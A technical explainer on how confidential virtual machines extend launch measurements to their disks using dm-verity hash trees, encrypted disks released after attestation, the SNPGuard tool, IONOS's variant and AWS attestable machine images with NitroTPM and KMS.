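# Tying a Confidential Virtual Machine's Disks to Its Launch Measurement with dm-verity and Attested Disk Encryption

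## Why the launch measurement stops short of the disk, and how a hash tree extends it

A confidential virtual machine (VM) is one whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the computer that runs it. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out such machines. On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among many virtual ones, can read and change anything in their memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a design that treats the hypervisor as an adversary. The hypervisor still schedules the VM and operates its disks and network, but it never holds the keys to the VM's memory.

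This protection does not cover disks. The VM's operating system, its application software and, on a server for AI models, the model weights all come from storage that the host controls. "Host" here means everything outside the VM, including the physical machine, the hypervisor and the company that operates them. Two techniques extend the protection to disks. One checks the contents of a read-only disk against a hash that is part of what the processor measures when the VM starts. The other encrypts the disk and releases the key only to a VM that has proved its state.

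### What the processor measures at launch

While the host builds a VM under SEV-SNP, it passes the starting contents of memory, one 4 KiB page at a time, to the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip. For each page the Secure Processor hashes a record of five items:

new digest = SHA-384(current digest ∥ SHA-384 of the page ∥ address ∥ page type ∥ permissions)

Each digest is an input to the next, so changing a single byte, the order of the pages, or their addresses changes the final value. This 48-byte value is the launch measurement.

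A running VM can request an attestation report from the Secure Processor. The report is a signed statement of about 1 KB that contains the launch measurement, the platform's firmware versions and 64 bytes supplied by the VM. The verifier, which decides whether to trust the VM, checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the measurement with the expected value. The 64 bytes often hold a random number from the verifier, which prevents an old report from being reused, or the hash of a key that ties the verifier's network connection to this VM. A match establishes which software started, but not whether that software is safe, because a backdoored image also produces a valid report.

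The measurement is complete before the VM executes its first instruction, so it cannot cover anything the VM reads afterwards. Asad and colleagues list filesystems mounted from disk and code that the VM downloads among the omissions. Measuring the disk the same way would be impractical because, at one call per page, an 8 GiB disk image would need 2,097,152 calls and would then occupy 8 GiB of the VM's memory.

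A milder version of the idea works for small systems. Linux starts from an initramfs (also "initrd"), a small filesystem held in memory that normally just finds and mounts the real one, and a builder can pack the whole operating system into it. The Confidential Containers project, which runs containers inside confidential VMs, considers this option in *Building Trust into OS images for Confidential Containers*. It objects that, in the worst case, this uses about twice the initramfs's size in memory, because the compressed copy stays there beside the unpacked one.

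Until 2021, the launch measurement did not cover the kernel either. In *Securing Linux VM boot with AMD SEV measurement*, Murik and Franke examined "direct boot", in which QEMU, the program that runs the VM on the host, supplies the kernel, the initramfs and the kernel command line (the options Linux receives at boot). QEMU put only the firmware into the VM's initial memory. The firmware fetched the other items from the host after the measurement, so a host could substitute a malicious kernel without changing the measurement.

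The remedy was to place a small table in the initial memory with the SHA-256 hashes of the kernel, the initramfs and the command line. The processor measures the table together with the firmware, and the firmware loads only files whose hashes are in the table. The measurement changes if the host enters the hash of its own kernel or swaps in firmware that skips the comparison. If the host enters the right hashes but delivers the wrong files, the measurement matches but the firmware will not load them. A short hash in measured memory can therefore be used to verify a large object outside it, including a disk, as long as measured code makes the comparison.

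### EVE OS: a measured boot with an editable disk

A flaw in EVE OS shows what an attacker can do when the measurements end at the kernel. EVE OS is an operating system for edge nodes, small ruggedized computers that are often kept in physically insecure places. It is not a confidential VM, and it uses a hardware security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), for its measurements, but confidential VMs use the same mechanism in virtual form.

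A virtual TPM (vTPM) is a software TPM that a cloud provider attaches to a VM. Its measurements are only as trustworthy as the environment it runs in. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* states that Google's hypervisor manages the vTPM of its VMs. SEV-SNP also allows a vTPM to run inside the confidential VM, at a privilege level that neither the host nor the VM's own operating system can access.

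A platform configuration register (PCR) is one of typically 24 registers in a TPM or vTPM. Software cannot write a chosen value into the registers that record the boot. It can only extend them:

new value = hash(old value ∥ hash(measured data))

In a measured boot, each stage extends a PCR with the hash of the next stage before starting it. The final PCR values depend on all the hashes and their order.

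Sealing binds a secret, usually a disk key, to PCR values. The TPM records the values of the selected PCRs with the secret and releases it only while the PCRs hold those values. A policy can also accept any values signed with a designated key, which helps with updates because each new kernel changes the PCRs.

EVE OS keeps user data in an encrypted "vault" and seals its key in this way. In September 2023 the Automotive Security Research Group (ASRG) published *Rootfs Not Protected*, an advisory on a vulnerability in the scheme. The PCR values covered the BIOS, the boot loader, the kernel command line and the initramfs, but not the whole root filesystem, which holds the operating system's programs. By default that filesystem uses squashfs, a compressed read-only format, but an attacker could still unpack the image, change files, repack it and overwrite the partition. One of EVE's own containers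 included the tools for unpacking and repacking the image.

At the next boot, all the sealed registers would hold their expected values, so the TPM would release the key and the attacker's system would open the vault. Remote attestation would also fail to detect the change, according to the project's February 2026 advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-5H7V-G49C-H887* (2026) reproduces.

Published accounts of the repair disagree. The 2023 advisory called the first fixes partial because they added only a configuration partition to the measurements, and it said that version 9.0.0 reopened the problem by moving that measurement to a register outside the measured boot. But the project's advisory lists 8.6.0 and 8.12.1-lts as fixed versions. ZEDEDA's *TPM PCR Index Security Implications* documents the current design, in which the boot loader hashes the entire root filesystem image into PCR 13.

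The attack is easier against a confidential VM, and that repair is weaker. The host doesn't need to remove a disk from a casing, because the VM's disk is usually a file or a network volume that the host already controls. Hashing a whole image before boot requires reading all of it, which is tolerable for a compact edge system but slow for a large disk. A hostile host could also supply the genuine bytes while the boot loader computes the hash, then supply different bytes when the VM rereads the same block. The VM therefore has to check the data every time it reads from the disk.

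### From the signed report to a disk block

The Linux kernel has a layer for this purpose, dm-verity, which sits between a read-only filesystem and its disk. It compares each block with a tree of hashes, and the single hash at the top, the root hash, commits to the entire disk. As *SNPGuard* (2024) puts it in describing a tool for SEV-SNP machines, the integrity of the root filesystem then comes down to the integrity of the root hash, which needs no secrecy. It can therefore travel as an option on the kernel command line. With direct boot under SEV-SNP, the chain has these links:

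1. The processor signs the attestation report, and the manufacturer's certificates vouch for the signing key. The verifier can rely on the launch measurement inside.
2. The launch measurement covers the firmware and the table of hashes. Through the table it fixes the kernel, the initramfs and the command line.
3. The command line contains the root hash. The measured initramfs takes it from there and opens the disk through dm-verity.
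4. The root hash fixes the top block of the hash tree, and each hash block fixes the blocks beneath it.
5. The lowest hash blocks fix the data blocks, one hash for each.

The owner calculates the expected launch measurement starting from the disk. A formatting tool computes the hash tree and prints the root hash, which the owner writes into the kernel command line. A program such as sev-snp-measure then calculates the measurement from the firmware, kernel, initramfs, command line, and the number and type of virtual processors. Changing one byte on the disk changes the root hash, and therefore the command line and the measurement, so the verifier still compares only one 48-byte value.

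The third link is the easiest to get wrong because it depends on the initramfs. If the initramfs mounts the disk directly, without using the root hash on the command line to verify it, the hash provides no protection.

The place where the command line leaves its trace differs from platform to platform:

- **SEV-SNP with direct boot.** QEMU puts the table of hashes into a 4 KiB page of its own and has the Secure Processor measure the whole page, as a change recorded in QEMU's *i386/sev* explains. The command line is then part of the launch measurement.
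- **Intel TDX.** A TDX machine has run-time measurement registers, which software extends much like PCRs but which Intel's TDX module keeps out of the host's reach. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, the kernel and its command line go into the register RTMR[2].
- **vTPM.** The boot loader GRUB records the command line in PCR 8. A unified kernel image (UKI), one file that holds kernel, initramfs and command line together, goes into PCR 11. UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* assigns PCR 12 to a command line that replaces the built-in one, so a verifier that relies on a UKI has to look at both registers.

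These records are not all equally trustworthy. On Google Cloud, the SEV-SNP launch measurement covers the firmware and the starting state of the virtual processors, but not the kernel or its command line. Measurements of those go into the vTPM, which Google's hypervisor manages, and Google Cloud itself classes them as software attested. A verifier can still follow the chain down to the disk, but it must trust Google for the kernel and command-line measurements in the middle.

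### How dm-verity checks a block

The owner creates the hash tree once, when the disk image is finished. With the usual settings, the formatting tool divides the disk into 4,096-byte blocks, adds a salt (a random value that is not secret) to the front of each block, and hashes the result with SHA-256. Each hash is 32 bytes long, so 128 of them fill one 4,096-byte hash block. The tool then hashes the hash blocks in the same way and repeats this until one block remains. The salted hash of that block is the root hash.

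For a disk of 8 GiB the tree looks like this:

| Level | Blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2,097,152 | 8 GiB |
| First hash level | 16,384 | 64 MiB |
| Second hash level | 128 | 512 KiB |
| Top | 1 | 4 KiB |

The 16,513 hash blocks take up about 64.5 MiB, or 0.79% of the data's size. This proportion hardly varies with disk size, because the sum 1/128 + 1/128² + … approaches 1/127.

Suppose a program in the VM reads a file that occupies data block 1,000,000, counting from zero. The kernel fetches the block from the host, hashes it with the salt, and compares the result with entry 64 of block 7,812 on the first hash level. Block 7,812 also comes from the host, so the kernel hashes it and compares the result with entry 4 of block 61 on the second level. It then checks block 61 against entry 61 of the top block, and the top block against the root hash. The first read therefore takes four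 hash computations. The kernel doesn't recheck a hash block unless it has to fetch it from the disk again, so most later reads need only one computation. The effect on read speed depends on the workload.

The tree can safely sit on the host's disk, next to the data or on a separate device. If the host plants a backdoor in data block 1,000,000, the block no longer matches its entry in the tree. The host can correct the entry, but that changes the hash of tree block 7,812. Correcting that hash changes tree block 61, and correcting that block's hash changes the top block. The top block then no longer matches the root hash, which the kernel took from the measured command line and keeps in encrypted memory. To pass this check, the host would need a different block with the same SHA-256 hash, and nobody knows how to find one. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page names the root hash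 as the value to trust, since nothing further authenticates it.

The salt, block sizes and number of blocks also need to be verified. They are normally stored in a header on the disk, which the kernel's verity code does not read. A user-space program is supposed to verify this header. Alternatively, the owner can omit it and pass all the parameters on a verified command line.

When a hash does not match, the read fails with an input/output error by default. Confidential Containers demonstrates this on a 100 MiB disk by changing one letter of a file directly in the disk image, at byte 100,663,296, so that "CoCo" becomes "DoCo". The disk still opens and the filesystem still mounts, because neither step reads the altered block. The error appears only on an attempt to read the file, when the kernel logs that data block 24,576 is corrupted. Because blocks are verified only when they are read,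 a VM can start normally from a damaged disk and fail much later.

Several options change how the kernel responds to a mismatch. It can restart the machine or halt it with a panic, which suits a server that should not continue on a disk under attack. It can also try to repair the block from error-correcting data, checking the result against the same hash. With ignore_corruption, the kernel logs the mismatch but returns the data anyway, which removes the protection. These options therefore belong in the measured command line or the measured initramfs, where the verifier can refuse them. None of them keeps the VM running if the host deliberately damages the disk, but the host can already switch the VM off at any time.

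### The option that checks each block only once

With dm-verity's check_at_most_once option, the kernel keeps one bit for each data block, sets the bit after the first successful check and skips the check on all later reads. This saves work, but the kernel won't detect changes made to a block after its bit is set. Patrik Torstensson, an engineer at Google, proposed the option in March 2018 for phones with little memory and slow processors, and tested it on entry-level Android devices.

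Broz (2018), in *[PATCH] Add an option to dm-verity to validate hashes at most once*, replied with a question about a case in which the kernel verifies a block and sets its bit, the underlying device then changes, and the kernel drops its cached copy. Broz asked whether the kernel would use the block unverified the next time it read it. He added that reading the whole device once would in effect turn verification off. Torstensson (2018), in *[PATCH] Add an option to dm-verity to validate hashes at most once*, confirmed that the option covers only attacks on offline storage. He and his colleagues had considered resetting the bits at certain events but decided against it.

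For a phone this is a defensible choice, since an attacker who takes the storage out must at some point put it back and restart. But a confidential VM's host serves every read while the VM runs, and Linux discards cached blocks when it needs memory, so the VM will read some blocks again. The host can tell a first read from a repeat, so it can return the genuine block the first time and an altered one later. With this option, an owner can hold a valid attestation report with the correct root hash in the command line while the VM executes code that no hash covers.

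### Encryption, and what each tool protects

dm-verity leaves the disk readable to the host, and it gives the VM nowhere to write. An operating system image that anyone can download may not need secrecy. Customer data and private model weights do, and logs and databases need a disk that accepts changes. For these Linux offers encryption.

dm-crypt is the kernel layer that encrypts each sector on its way to the disk and decrypts it on the way back. The host sees only ciphertext, and the key stays in the VM's memory, which the processor protects. The usual cipher mode, AES-XTS, stores no check value. If the host alters part of a sector, dm-crypt decrypts that part to garbage and passes it on without an error.

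LUKS2 is the on-disk format normally used with dm-crypt. Its header records which cipher to use and holds the disk key encrypted, or wrapped, under a passphrase or another key. The header is on the same disk as the data, where the host can rewrite it.

dm-integrity stores a check value for each sector of a writable disk. Against a hostile host that value has to depend on a secret key, because the host could recompute a plain checksum. *Trusted Container Extensions for Container-based Confidential Computing* (2022) describes a system with both kinds of disk: dm-verity protects the VM images, while container images get dm-crypt with AES-XTS together with dm-integrity and a keyed check value, HMAC-SHA256.

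The VM can't keep its disk encryption key on the disk or the command line, where the host could read it. *A long way towards zero trust* (Kuznetsov, 2025) describes two other ways to supply the key. A remote party can send it after checking an attestation report, or a vTPM that keeps its state between boots can unseal it. In both cases, the key is only as safe as the measurements that govern its release. For example, EVE OS sealed its vault key correctly but still released it to a modified system.

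The tools protect different properties of a disk. Freshness in the last column means that a read returns the latest version written.

| Tool | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| dm-verity with a measured root hash | No | Yes, for every block | Yes, within one image |
| dm-crypt with AES-XTS, usually in LUKS2 format | Yes | No | No |
| dm-crypt with dm-integrity and a keyed check value | Yes | Yes, sector by sector | No |
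| vTPM, PCRs and sealing | For the sealed key only | Detects changes to what the boot measured | None for the disk's contents |

dm-verity obtains freshness cheaply because its disk never changes: each position has one valid content, and an older block fails the check like any other wrong block. The host can still start an entire older image along with the command line that belongs to it. The launch measurement is then the old one, so the verifier has to strike outdated values from its list. Writable disks have no such fixed reference. If the host saves an encrypted sector with its check value and puts both back a week later, the check succeeds, because the VM did once write exactly that data. Defence against this kind of rollback needs a record of the latest state in a place that the host cannot rewind.

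## SNPGuard: one tool that boots a verified disk or an encrypted one

A measured program has to open the disk correctly, whether dm-verity or encryption protects it. *SNPGuard* describes an open-source tool that builds such a program for SEV-SNP machines and supports both methods. Luca Wilke of the University of Lübeck and Gianluca Scopelliti of Ericsson and KU Leuven wrote it because they knew of no tool that joined the existing components from start to finish. In their July 2024 slides, they label parts of AMD's own example code "insecure" and "not documented". SNPGuard is a technical demo, and its README advises against using it in production.

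### Testing the first stage

The tool's first stage consists of the firmware, the kernel, the initramfs and the kernel command line. The host supplies and can read all four, so they must not contain secrets. The firmware is a special build of OVMF, the open-source UEFI firmware for virtual machines, that supports the table of hashes described above. QEMU fills in this table on the host, and OVMF checks the other three items against it before starting the kernel.

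In the example that Murik and Franke print, the table takes up 168 bytes. It has an 18-byte header and three 50-byte entries, each with an identifier, a length and a SHA-256 hash. The initramfs entry holds the hash of an empty file, so a host can't add an initramfs to a VM whose owner wanted none.

Besides the substitutions described earlier, the host can leave an entry out of the table or make a transfer fail. The outcomes are:

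| What the host does | Launch measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loads firmware that skips the comparison | Wrong | The VM runs, but the verifier rejects its report |
| Enters the hash of its own kernel | Wrong | The VM runs, but the verifier rejects its report |
| Leaves an entry out of the table | Wrong | OVMF accepts any file for that entry, but the verifier rejects the report |
| Enters the right hashes and delivers other files | Right | OVMF halts |
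| Enters the right hashes and makes the transfer fail | Right | OVMF halts |

If the table has no entry for a file, the function that performs the check returns success and, according to a comment in its source code, the file goes unmeasured (IBM, 2021). The owner must therefore calculate the expected measurement from a table with all three entries. If that table lacked the command line, the verifier would accept a VM with any command line, and so with any root hash.

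The same code halts the VM when a transfer fails, so that a host can't use the failure to avoid the comparison. Firmware that continues after an error is dangerous. For example, *The Possible OVMF vulnerability in BDS phase*, an undated and unsigned report, describes OVMF releases from 2022 and 2023 that could start a program from any attached drive after a direct boot failed.

In the first three cases, the processor starts the VM anyway, and the fraud is detected only when somebody checks a report. To catch it earlier, an owner can supply an ID block, a signed record of the expected measurement, which the Secure Processor compares with the actual measurement before the VM runs. The host could omit the block, but the attestation report shows which keys signed it, so the verifier can require it.

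A launch can also fail the check without any tampering. The measurement depends on settings such as the number of virtual processors, so SNPGuard keeps these settings in one file that both the launch script and the verification program read. Wilke and Scopelliti found that some versions of AMD's software changed the processors' starting state, which could make the measurement differ from the expected value. They now provide fixed copies of the QEMU, OVMF and Linux versions that work together.

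### Booting a verified disk

SNPGuard offers an "integrity-only" workflow for disks without secrets. A script copies the root filesystem from an existing Linux image, deletes the SSH host keys (which identify the server to people who log in), and writes a dm-verity hash tree to a second disk. The root hash goes on the kernel command line. The owner has to remove any other secrets by hand, because the host can read the whole disk.

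At boot, a short shell script in the initramfs opens the disk through dm-verity, using the root hash from the command line. Many Linux programs fail if they cannot write to certain directories, so the script then creates writable filesystems in memory and copies the directories' contents into them. The README lists the directories with their maximum sizes: 8 GiB for /home, 2 GiB for /var, and 1 GiB each for /etc and /tmp. SEV-SNP protects these copies as it does the rest of the VM's memory.

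The script also generates new SSH host keys. It requests an attestation report with the fingerprint of the new public key in the 64-byte guest data field, and stores the report in /etc. It then runs switch_root, which replaces the initramfs with the real root filesystem and starts the operating system.

The owner can check the VM at any later time. A program fetches the report over SSH, verifies it, and checks that the fingerprint in the report matches the SSH key of the server that answered. Without the fingerprint, the host could start a genuine VM, copy its report and present it from a different machine. The stored report contains no nonce (a random number that the verifier supplies for one use), but an old copy is of little use to the host without the private SSH key, which is needed to answer the connection and exists only in the VM's encrypted memory.

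Everything written to the four directories disappears when the VM shuts down. The README suggests attaching another disk for permanent data and encrypting it, for example with a key that the Secure Processor derives. Copying the directories also lengthens the boot and uses memory. If one of the in-memory filesystems fills up during the copy, the kernel may panic, and if the VM runs out of memory, QEMU kills it.

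Another risk in the example setup is the command-line option console=ttyS0, which sends console output through memory that the host can read. The option makes the demonstration easier to follow, but the README tells owners to remove it on a remote production machine.

### Which copy of a block the kernel hashes

Checking a disk block is useless if the host can change the data afterwards. The virtual disk device cannot write into the VM's encrypted memory, so SEV-SNP VMs allocate buffers for input and output and share them with the host (Kalra, 2024, *x86/sev*). If dm-verity hashed a block in such a buffer and a program later read it from the same place, the host could swap the block in between.

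Linux avoids this by copying each block from the shared buffer, where the device puts it, into a private page before the disk driver reports the read as complete. dm-verity starts its check only after that, and it hashes the same private page that the filesystem uses. If the host changes the shared buffer before the copy, the hash doesn't match, and any later change has no effect. This holds for the usual virtual disk driver, which uses the kernel's standard functions for device transfers.

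The page is private from the host, but not always from programs inside the VM. A program can ask the kernel to read several blocks directly into the same buffer in the program's memory, so one block can overwrite another before dm-verity checks it. dm-verity used to report this as corruption even though the disk was sound. With a patch by Mikulas Patocka of Red Hat, the kernel now responds to a failed check by reading the block again into a buffer that the program cannot modify, and hashing it there. It passes the data on only if this second check succeeds.

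### Sending the key for an encrypted disk

A VM with an encrypted root filesystem needs the disk key before it can start its real operating system, but nobody should send the key until attestation has verified the VM's state.

On the first generations of SEV, the owner supplied the key before the VM ran. *Deploying Encrypted Images for Confidential Computing* (Bottomley, 2021) describes a version in which the firmware contains the boot loader GRUB. The host loads this firmware and pauses the launch. The Secure Processor measures the firmware, and the owner checks the measurement and returns the disk password, encrypted so that only the Secure Processor can read it. The Secure Processor places the password in the VM's memory, the VM starts, and GRUB unlocks the disk.

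This procedure keeps even the kernel and initramfs inside the encrypted disk, but the owner has to prepare a new encrypted message for every start because each launch uses a new random number to prevent replay. Bottomley considered this a minor annoyance for a single VM but a serious problem for services that start VMs automatically. He suggested that a hardware security module, a device that protects keys, could prepare the messages on the owner's behalf.

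Murik and Feldman-Fitzthum (2022) pointed out in *Securely booting confidential VMs with encrypted disk* that the procedure does not carry over to SEV-SNP or TDX, where a VM requests its own report after it has started. They outlined an alternative in which the initramfs obtains a nonce from the owner, sends back a report and receives the disk passphrase. SNPGuard implements this idea and adds a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which each party combines its own private key with the other's public key to derive a shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot compute.

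The exchange takes place while the VM waits in its initramfs:

1. **Owner to VM.** The owner requests a report and sends a nonce.
2. **VM to Secure Processor.** The VM generates a Diffie-Hellman key pair for this boot only. It requests a report with the public key and the nonce in the guest data field.
3. **VM to owner.** The VM sends the signed report.
4. **Owner to VM.** The owner checks the signature, the launch measurement and the nonce. The owner then generates a key pair, computes the shared secret, encrypts the disk key with it and sends the result along with the new public key.
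5. **Inside the VM.** The VM computes the same secret, decrypts the disk key, unlocks the disk and starts the operating system.

The connection itself needs no protection, because the host can read the report without harm and cannot forge the Secure Processor's signature. The owner also encrypts the disk key in a way that reveals tampering.

The VM puts its public key inside the signed report so that the host can't replace the key without invalidating the signature. If the VM sent the key beside the report instead, the host could start the genuine VM, pass its valid report to the owner and substitute its own public key. The owner would find nothing wrong with the report and would encrypt the disk key with the host's public key. The host could then decrypt the disk key and encrypt it again for the waiting VM, which would boot normally, so neither side would notice the theft.

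The nonce protects against a less direct attack that replays an old report. Without it, an attacker who extracted a VM's Diffie-Hellman private key through a flaw could keep sending that report and decrypting the answers, even after AMD repaired the flaw.

#### Who authenticates the owner?

The VM proves its identity through its attestation report, but the owner shows no certificate. Wilke and Scopelliti write that the owner proves their identity implicitly by sending the key that opens the disk. This protects the contents of the owner's disk but does not prevent the host from attaching a different one.

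The host could prepare its own encrypted disk, request a report from the VM as an owner would, and send the matching key. The genuine first stage would unlock this disk, and the host's operating system would run under the launch measurement the owner expects. The owner's files would remain secret, since the host lacks their key. But a customer who checked only the launch measurement might send new data to the host's system.

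The encrypted image keeps its original SSH host keys, which the host cannot read, so the owner can use them to recognize the right system. The README leaves it to the owner to compare the fingerprint when connecting. The integrity-only workflow does not have this gap, because its launch measurement includes the root hash and so identifies the disk.

The initramfs needs particular care in the encrypted workflow because it handles the disk key. Murik and Feldman-Fitzthum asked whether a host operator might steal the passphrase through its emergency shell, the command prompt that many Linux systems open when booting fails. A correct measurement would not rule this out if the initramfs the owner measured included such a shell.

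### Choosing between the two, or combining them

The choice depends mainly on whether the disk contains secrets and who is available when it restarts.

| | Integrity-only workflow | Encrypted workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy at rest | None | Root filesystem secret, first stage readable |
| Restart | Unattended | Waits for the owner's key |
| Changes to the system | Kept in memory, lost at shutdown | Kept on the disk |
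| Extra memory | Contents of four directories, up to 12 GiB | No copied directories |
| Speed | Probably faster disk access, slower boot | Probably slower disk access |

The operating system can restart unattended, but if the service needs a password or a private model, somebody still has to verify the VM and send that secret before the service can work.

The entries on speed are the authors' expectations, since they published no benchmarks. An encrypted disk with dm-integrity must decrypt each sector and verify its check value, while dm-verity only hashes the data. The actual difference in speed depends on the processor, the storage and the workload.

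*Trusted Container Extensions for Container-based Confidential Computing* had already combined the two methods. Ferdinand Brasser and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt built its system for SEV and ran each container in its own VM. Only the customer's container image needed encryption, because the VM's filesystem contained nothing confidential. They put the kernel's hash into OVMF, as SNPGuard does. They also built the kernel parameters into the image, because a host that supplied them could compromise the kernel.

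The system authenticates owners explicitly. On every host, a separate "Root VM" attests each new container VM and gives it its own certificate and its owner's. The owner and the VM then open a mutually authenticated connection, over which the owner sends the image key. The VM can therefore verify that instructions come from its owner, but customers have to trust the Root VM and the third party that installs it.

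Brasser and colleagues found that their protected containers ran the SPEC2017 processor benchmark 5.77% slower than ordinary containers, and that the web server NGINX handled 11.82% fewer requests than in an ordinary VM. They attributed the NGINX result mainly to memory encryption. None of their tests isolates the overhead of dm-verity or disk encryption, so the results don't show which of SNPGuard's workflows is faster.

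### Kernel updates and public clouds since 2024

The switch_root command changes the filesystem, but the kernel from the first stage keeps running, so a new kernel that the operating system installs on its own disk has no effect. To update the kernel, the owner has to rebuild the first stage and give the verifier a new measurement.

Wilke and Scopelliti considered kexec, a Linux feature that starts a new kernel from a running one, but it did not yet work in SEV-SNP VMs. One obstacle was that the second kernel had no record of the memory the first had shared with the host. Kalra's patch of October 2024 makes this memory private again before the switch, and Linus Torvalds merged it with related changes for Linux 6.13. SNPGuard's prebuilt packages use the older Linux 6.9.

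With kexec, a small first stage could unlock an encrypted disk and then start the kernel stored there, so kernel updates would no longer change the launch measurement. A dm-verity disk would benefit less, because a new kernel on the disk changes the root hash, which is on the measured command line. The authors also considered a first stage with only a boot loader, but this would have made their experiments harder to program.

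They had also planned to add a vTPM inside the VM. Narayanan, Almási and colleagues built one that keeps no state between boots (*Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs*, 2023). The host therefore has no stored state to attack, but the vTPM cannot unseal a disk key sealed during an earlier boot.

Public clouds were a larger obstacle because, in 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not let customers supply their own firmware. SNPGuard's complete workflows therefore needed a server on which the owner controlled the launch settings. On Google Cloud, the SEV-SNP launch measurement still leaves out the kernel and command line. However, the software for a more open service exists. According to QEMU's *Independent Guest Virtual Machine (IGVM) support*, QEMU can now configure an SEV-SNP VM from an IGVM file, a portable description of the VM's starting state.

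At least one public cloud now accepts launches that customers have measured themselves. IONOS's *Deploy a Confidential VM with SNPGuard* explains how to do this in one of the company's Frankfurt regions, although customers must ask its sales department to enable the feature. Despite its title, the tutorial uses a different tool, which IONOS developed. The customer uploads an encrypted disk with an extra partition that holds the kernel, the initramfs, the launch settings and an ID block. The customer also chooses the firmware file that goes into the expected measurement. If the host loaded different firmware, the Secure Processor's check of the ID block would fail and the VM would not start.

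IONOS's tool reverses the direction of the key exchange. At each boot, the initramfs contacts a server that the customer runs, which checks the report and releases the disk key, encrypted for that session. The customer doesn't have to be present at a restart, but the server must be reachable. The measured initramfs contains the server's address and certificate, so a host would also need the server's private key to pose as the owner. This makes the disk substitution described above much harder.

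The README of IONOS's tool describes solutions to two more of the earlier problems. For kernel updates, the running VM registers the new files with the server and writes them to a spare directory on the extra partition, and the next boot uses them without re-encrypting the disk. For restarts without a network, the VM can add a second key to the disk after its first successful attestation. The processor derives this key from the chip and the launch measurement, so the same software on the same chip can unlock the disk without the server. The customer gives up some control, because if a flaw later turns up in that software, removing its measurement from the server does not stop the host from booting it again on that chip.

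## Amazon's attestable machine images and the command line that could be appended

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a verified boot disk that works without customer-supplied firmware. In September 2025, AWS (2025) announced attestation for EC2, its service for renting virtual machines, or "instances". Customers could already build an instance that their own administrators could not log in to, and attestation now lets them verify that a particular instance was built that way. The feature also works on instances with GPUs and AI chips.

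The chain from a signed statement to a disk block resembles the one for SEV-SNP, except that a vTPM called NitroTPM holds the measurements and Amazon's hypervisor signs them.

### From the disk image to the released key

An Amazon Machine Image (AMI) is the template from which an instance gets its disk. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* describes a variant whose root filesystem uses the read-only format EROFS and whose dm-verity root hash is on the kernel command line inside a UKI.

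AWS's *Build the sample Amazon Linux 2023 image description* explains how to build a sample attestable image. The open-source tool KIWI NG builds the disk from a written description. A script then finds the UKI on the disk and runs nitro-tpm-pcr-compute, which calculates the PCR values that a genuine instance should report. The program reads only the UKI, but its result also depends on the root filesystem because the UKI contains the root hash. The sample image leaves out SSH, the serial console and Amazon's own remote login service.

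These reference values help only outsiders who can connect them to software they have examined. One way to do this is to rebuild the image and compare the values. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Samples* includes a second builder, based on the Nix package system, that produces a bit-for-bit identical image each time.

Amazon's Key Management Service (KMS) can act as the verifier. The owner of a KMS key writes the expected PCR values into the key's policy, and the instance obtains a secret as follows:

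1. The instance generates an RSA key pair and requests an attestation document that contains the public key.
2. The hypervisor signs the document, which also contains the current PCR values.
3. The instance sends the document to KMS with a request to decrypt something, such as a disk key.
4. KMS checks the document and compares its PCR values with the policy.
5. If they match, KMS encrypts the answer with the public key from the document.

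As in SNPGuard, the signed public key makes KMS's response useless to an eavesdropper or to anyone who replays a copied document. The protection against replay matters because, according to AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document*, KMS does not use the document's optional nonce. Because KMS is a permanent service, an instance can restart without waiting for its owner.

If a customer creates a key without specifying a key policy, AWS supplies one that gives the whole account full access, including decryption. Adding a rule for attested instances has little effect while this broader permission remains. The people the image is meant to exclude must also be unable to edit the policy.

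In a talk at re:Invent 2025, transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, two Amazon engineers demonstrated the system with a language model. The model's owner wants to let a customer run the model without seeing its weights, and the customer doesn't want to send prompts to the owner. The owner encrypts the weights (about 4 GB for Mistral 7B), and the customer starts the owner's attestable image in the customer's own account. The owner's KMS key releases the decryption key for the weights only if the PCR values match. The instance also extends PCR 15 with a hash of the weights, so the customer can check which model is running.

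### Amazon remains a trusted party

This design protects against the customer's own operators (in the demonstration, the operators of the account in which the model runs), but not against Amazon. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* places the root of trust in Amazon's Nitro system, the hardware and hypervisor beneath its instances, and the signing certificates chain to an Amazon root certificate. A compromised Nitro hypervisor could sign a document with any PCR values needed to pass verification.

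Amazon rents out SEV-SNP instances too, and AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the signatures on their attestation reports chain to AMD instead.

Amazon gives reasons to trust its hypervisor. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* states that no Amazon employee or system can log in to the Nitro hosts or read an instance's memory. AWS adds that outside firms, including the security company NCC Group, have validated the approach. An attestation document cannot confirm any of this to a customer who doubts Amazon, because Amazon's own system signs the document.

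Amazon also uses NitroTPM for its own AI services. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* reproduces an Amazon post about Mantle, an inference system in Amazon's Bedrock service. Attestation in Mantle covers the services that handle model weights and customer prompts. Amazon both runs that software and signs the measurements, so the check is less independent than in the demonstration, where the model owner and customer distrust each other but can both accept Amazon as a third party.

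### What the registers record

AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* names three registers for validating an attestable image:

| Register | What it records | When the policy should check it |
|---|---|---|
| PCR 4 | Programs started by the UEFI firmware, including the whole UKI | Standard boot |
| PCR 7 | The Secure Boot policy | Secure Boot |
| PCR 12 | A command line passed to the UKI from outside | Standard boot, together with PCR 4 |

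PCR 0 and PCR 1 normally record a machine's firmware and its data. On these instances they hold constant values, because Amazon controls the earliest boot code and wants to update it without breaking customers' policies. A customer therefore cannot use them to detect a change in that code.

PCR 4 covers the root filesystem indirectly. The UKI is an executable file, and before starting it the firmware hashes the whole file, including the built-in command line that contains the root hash. The boot stub, a small program at the front of the UKI, separately measures the file's sections one by one into PCR 11.

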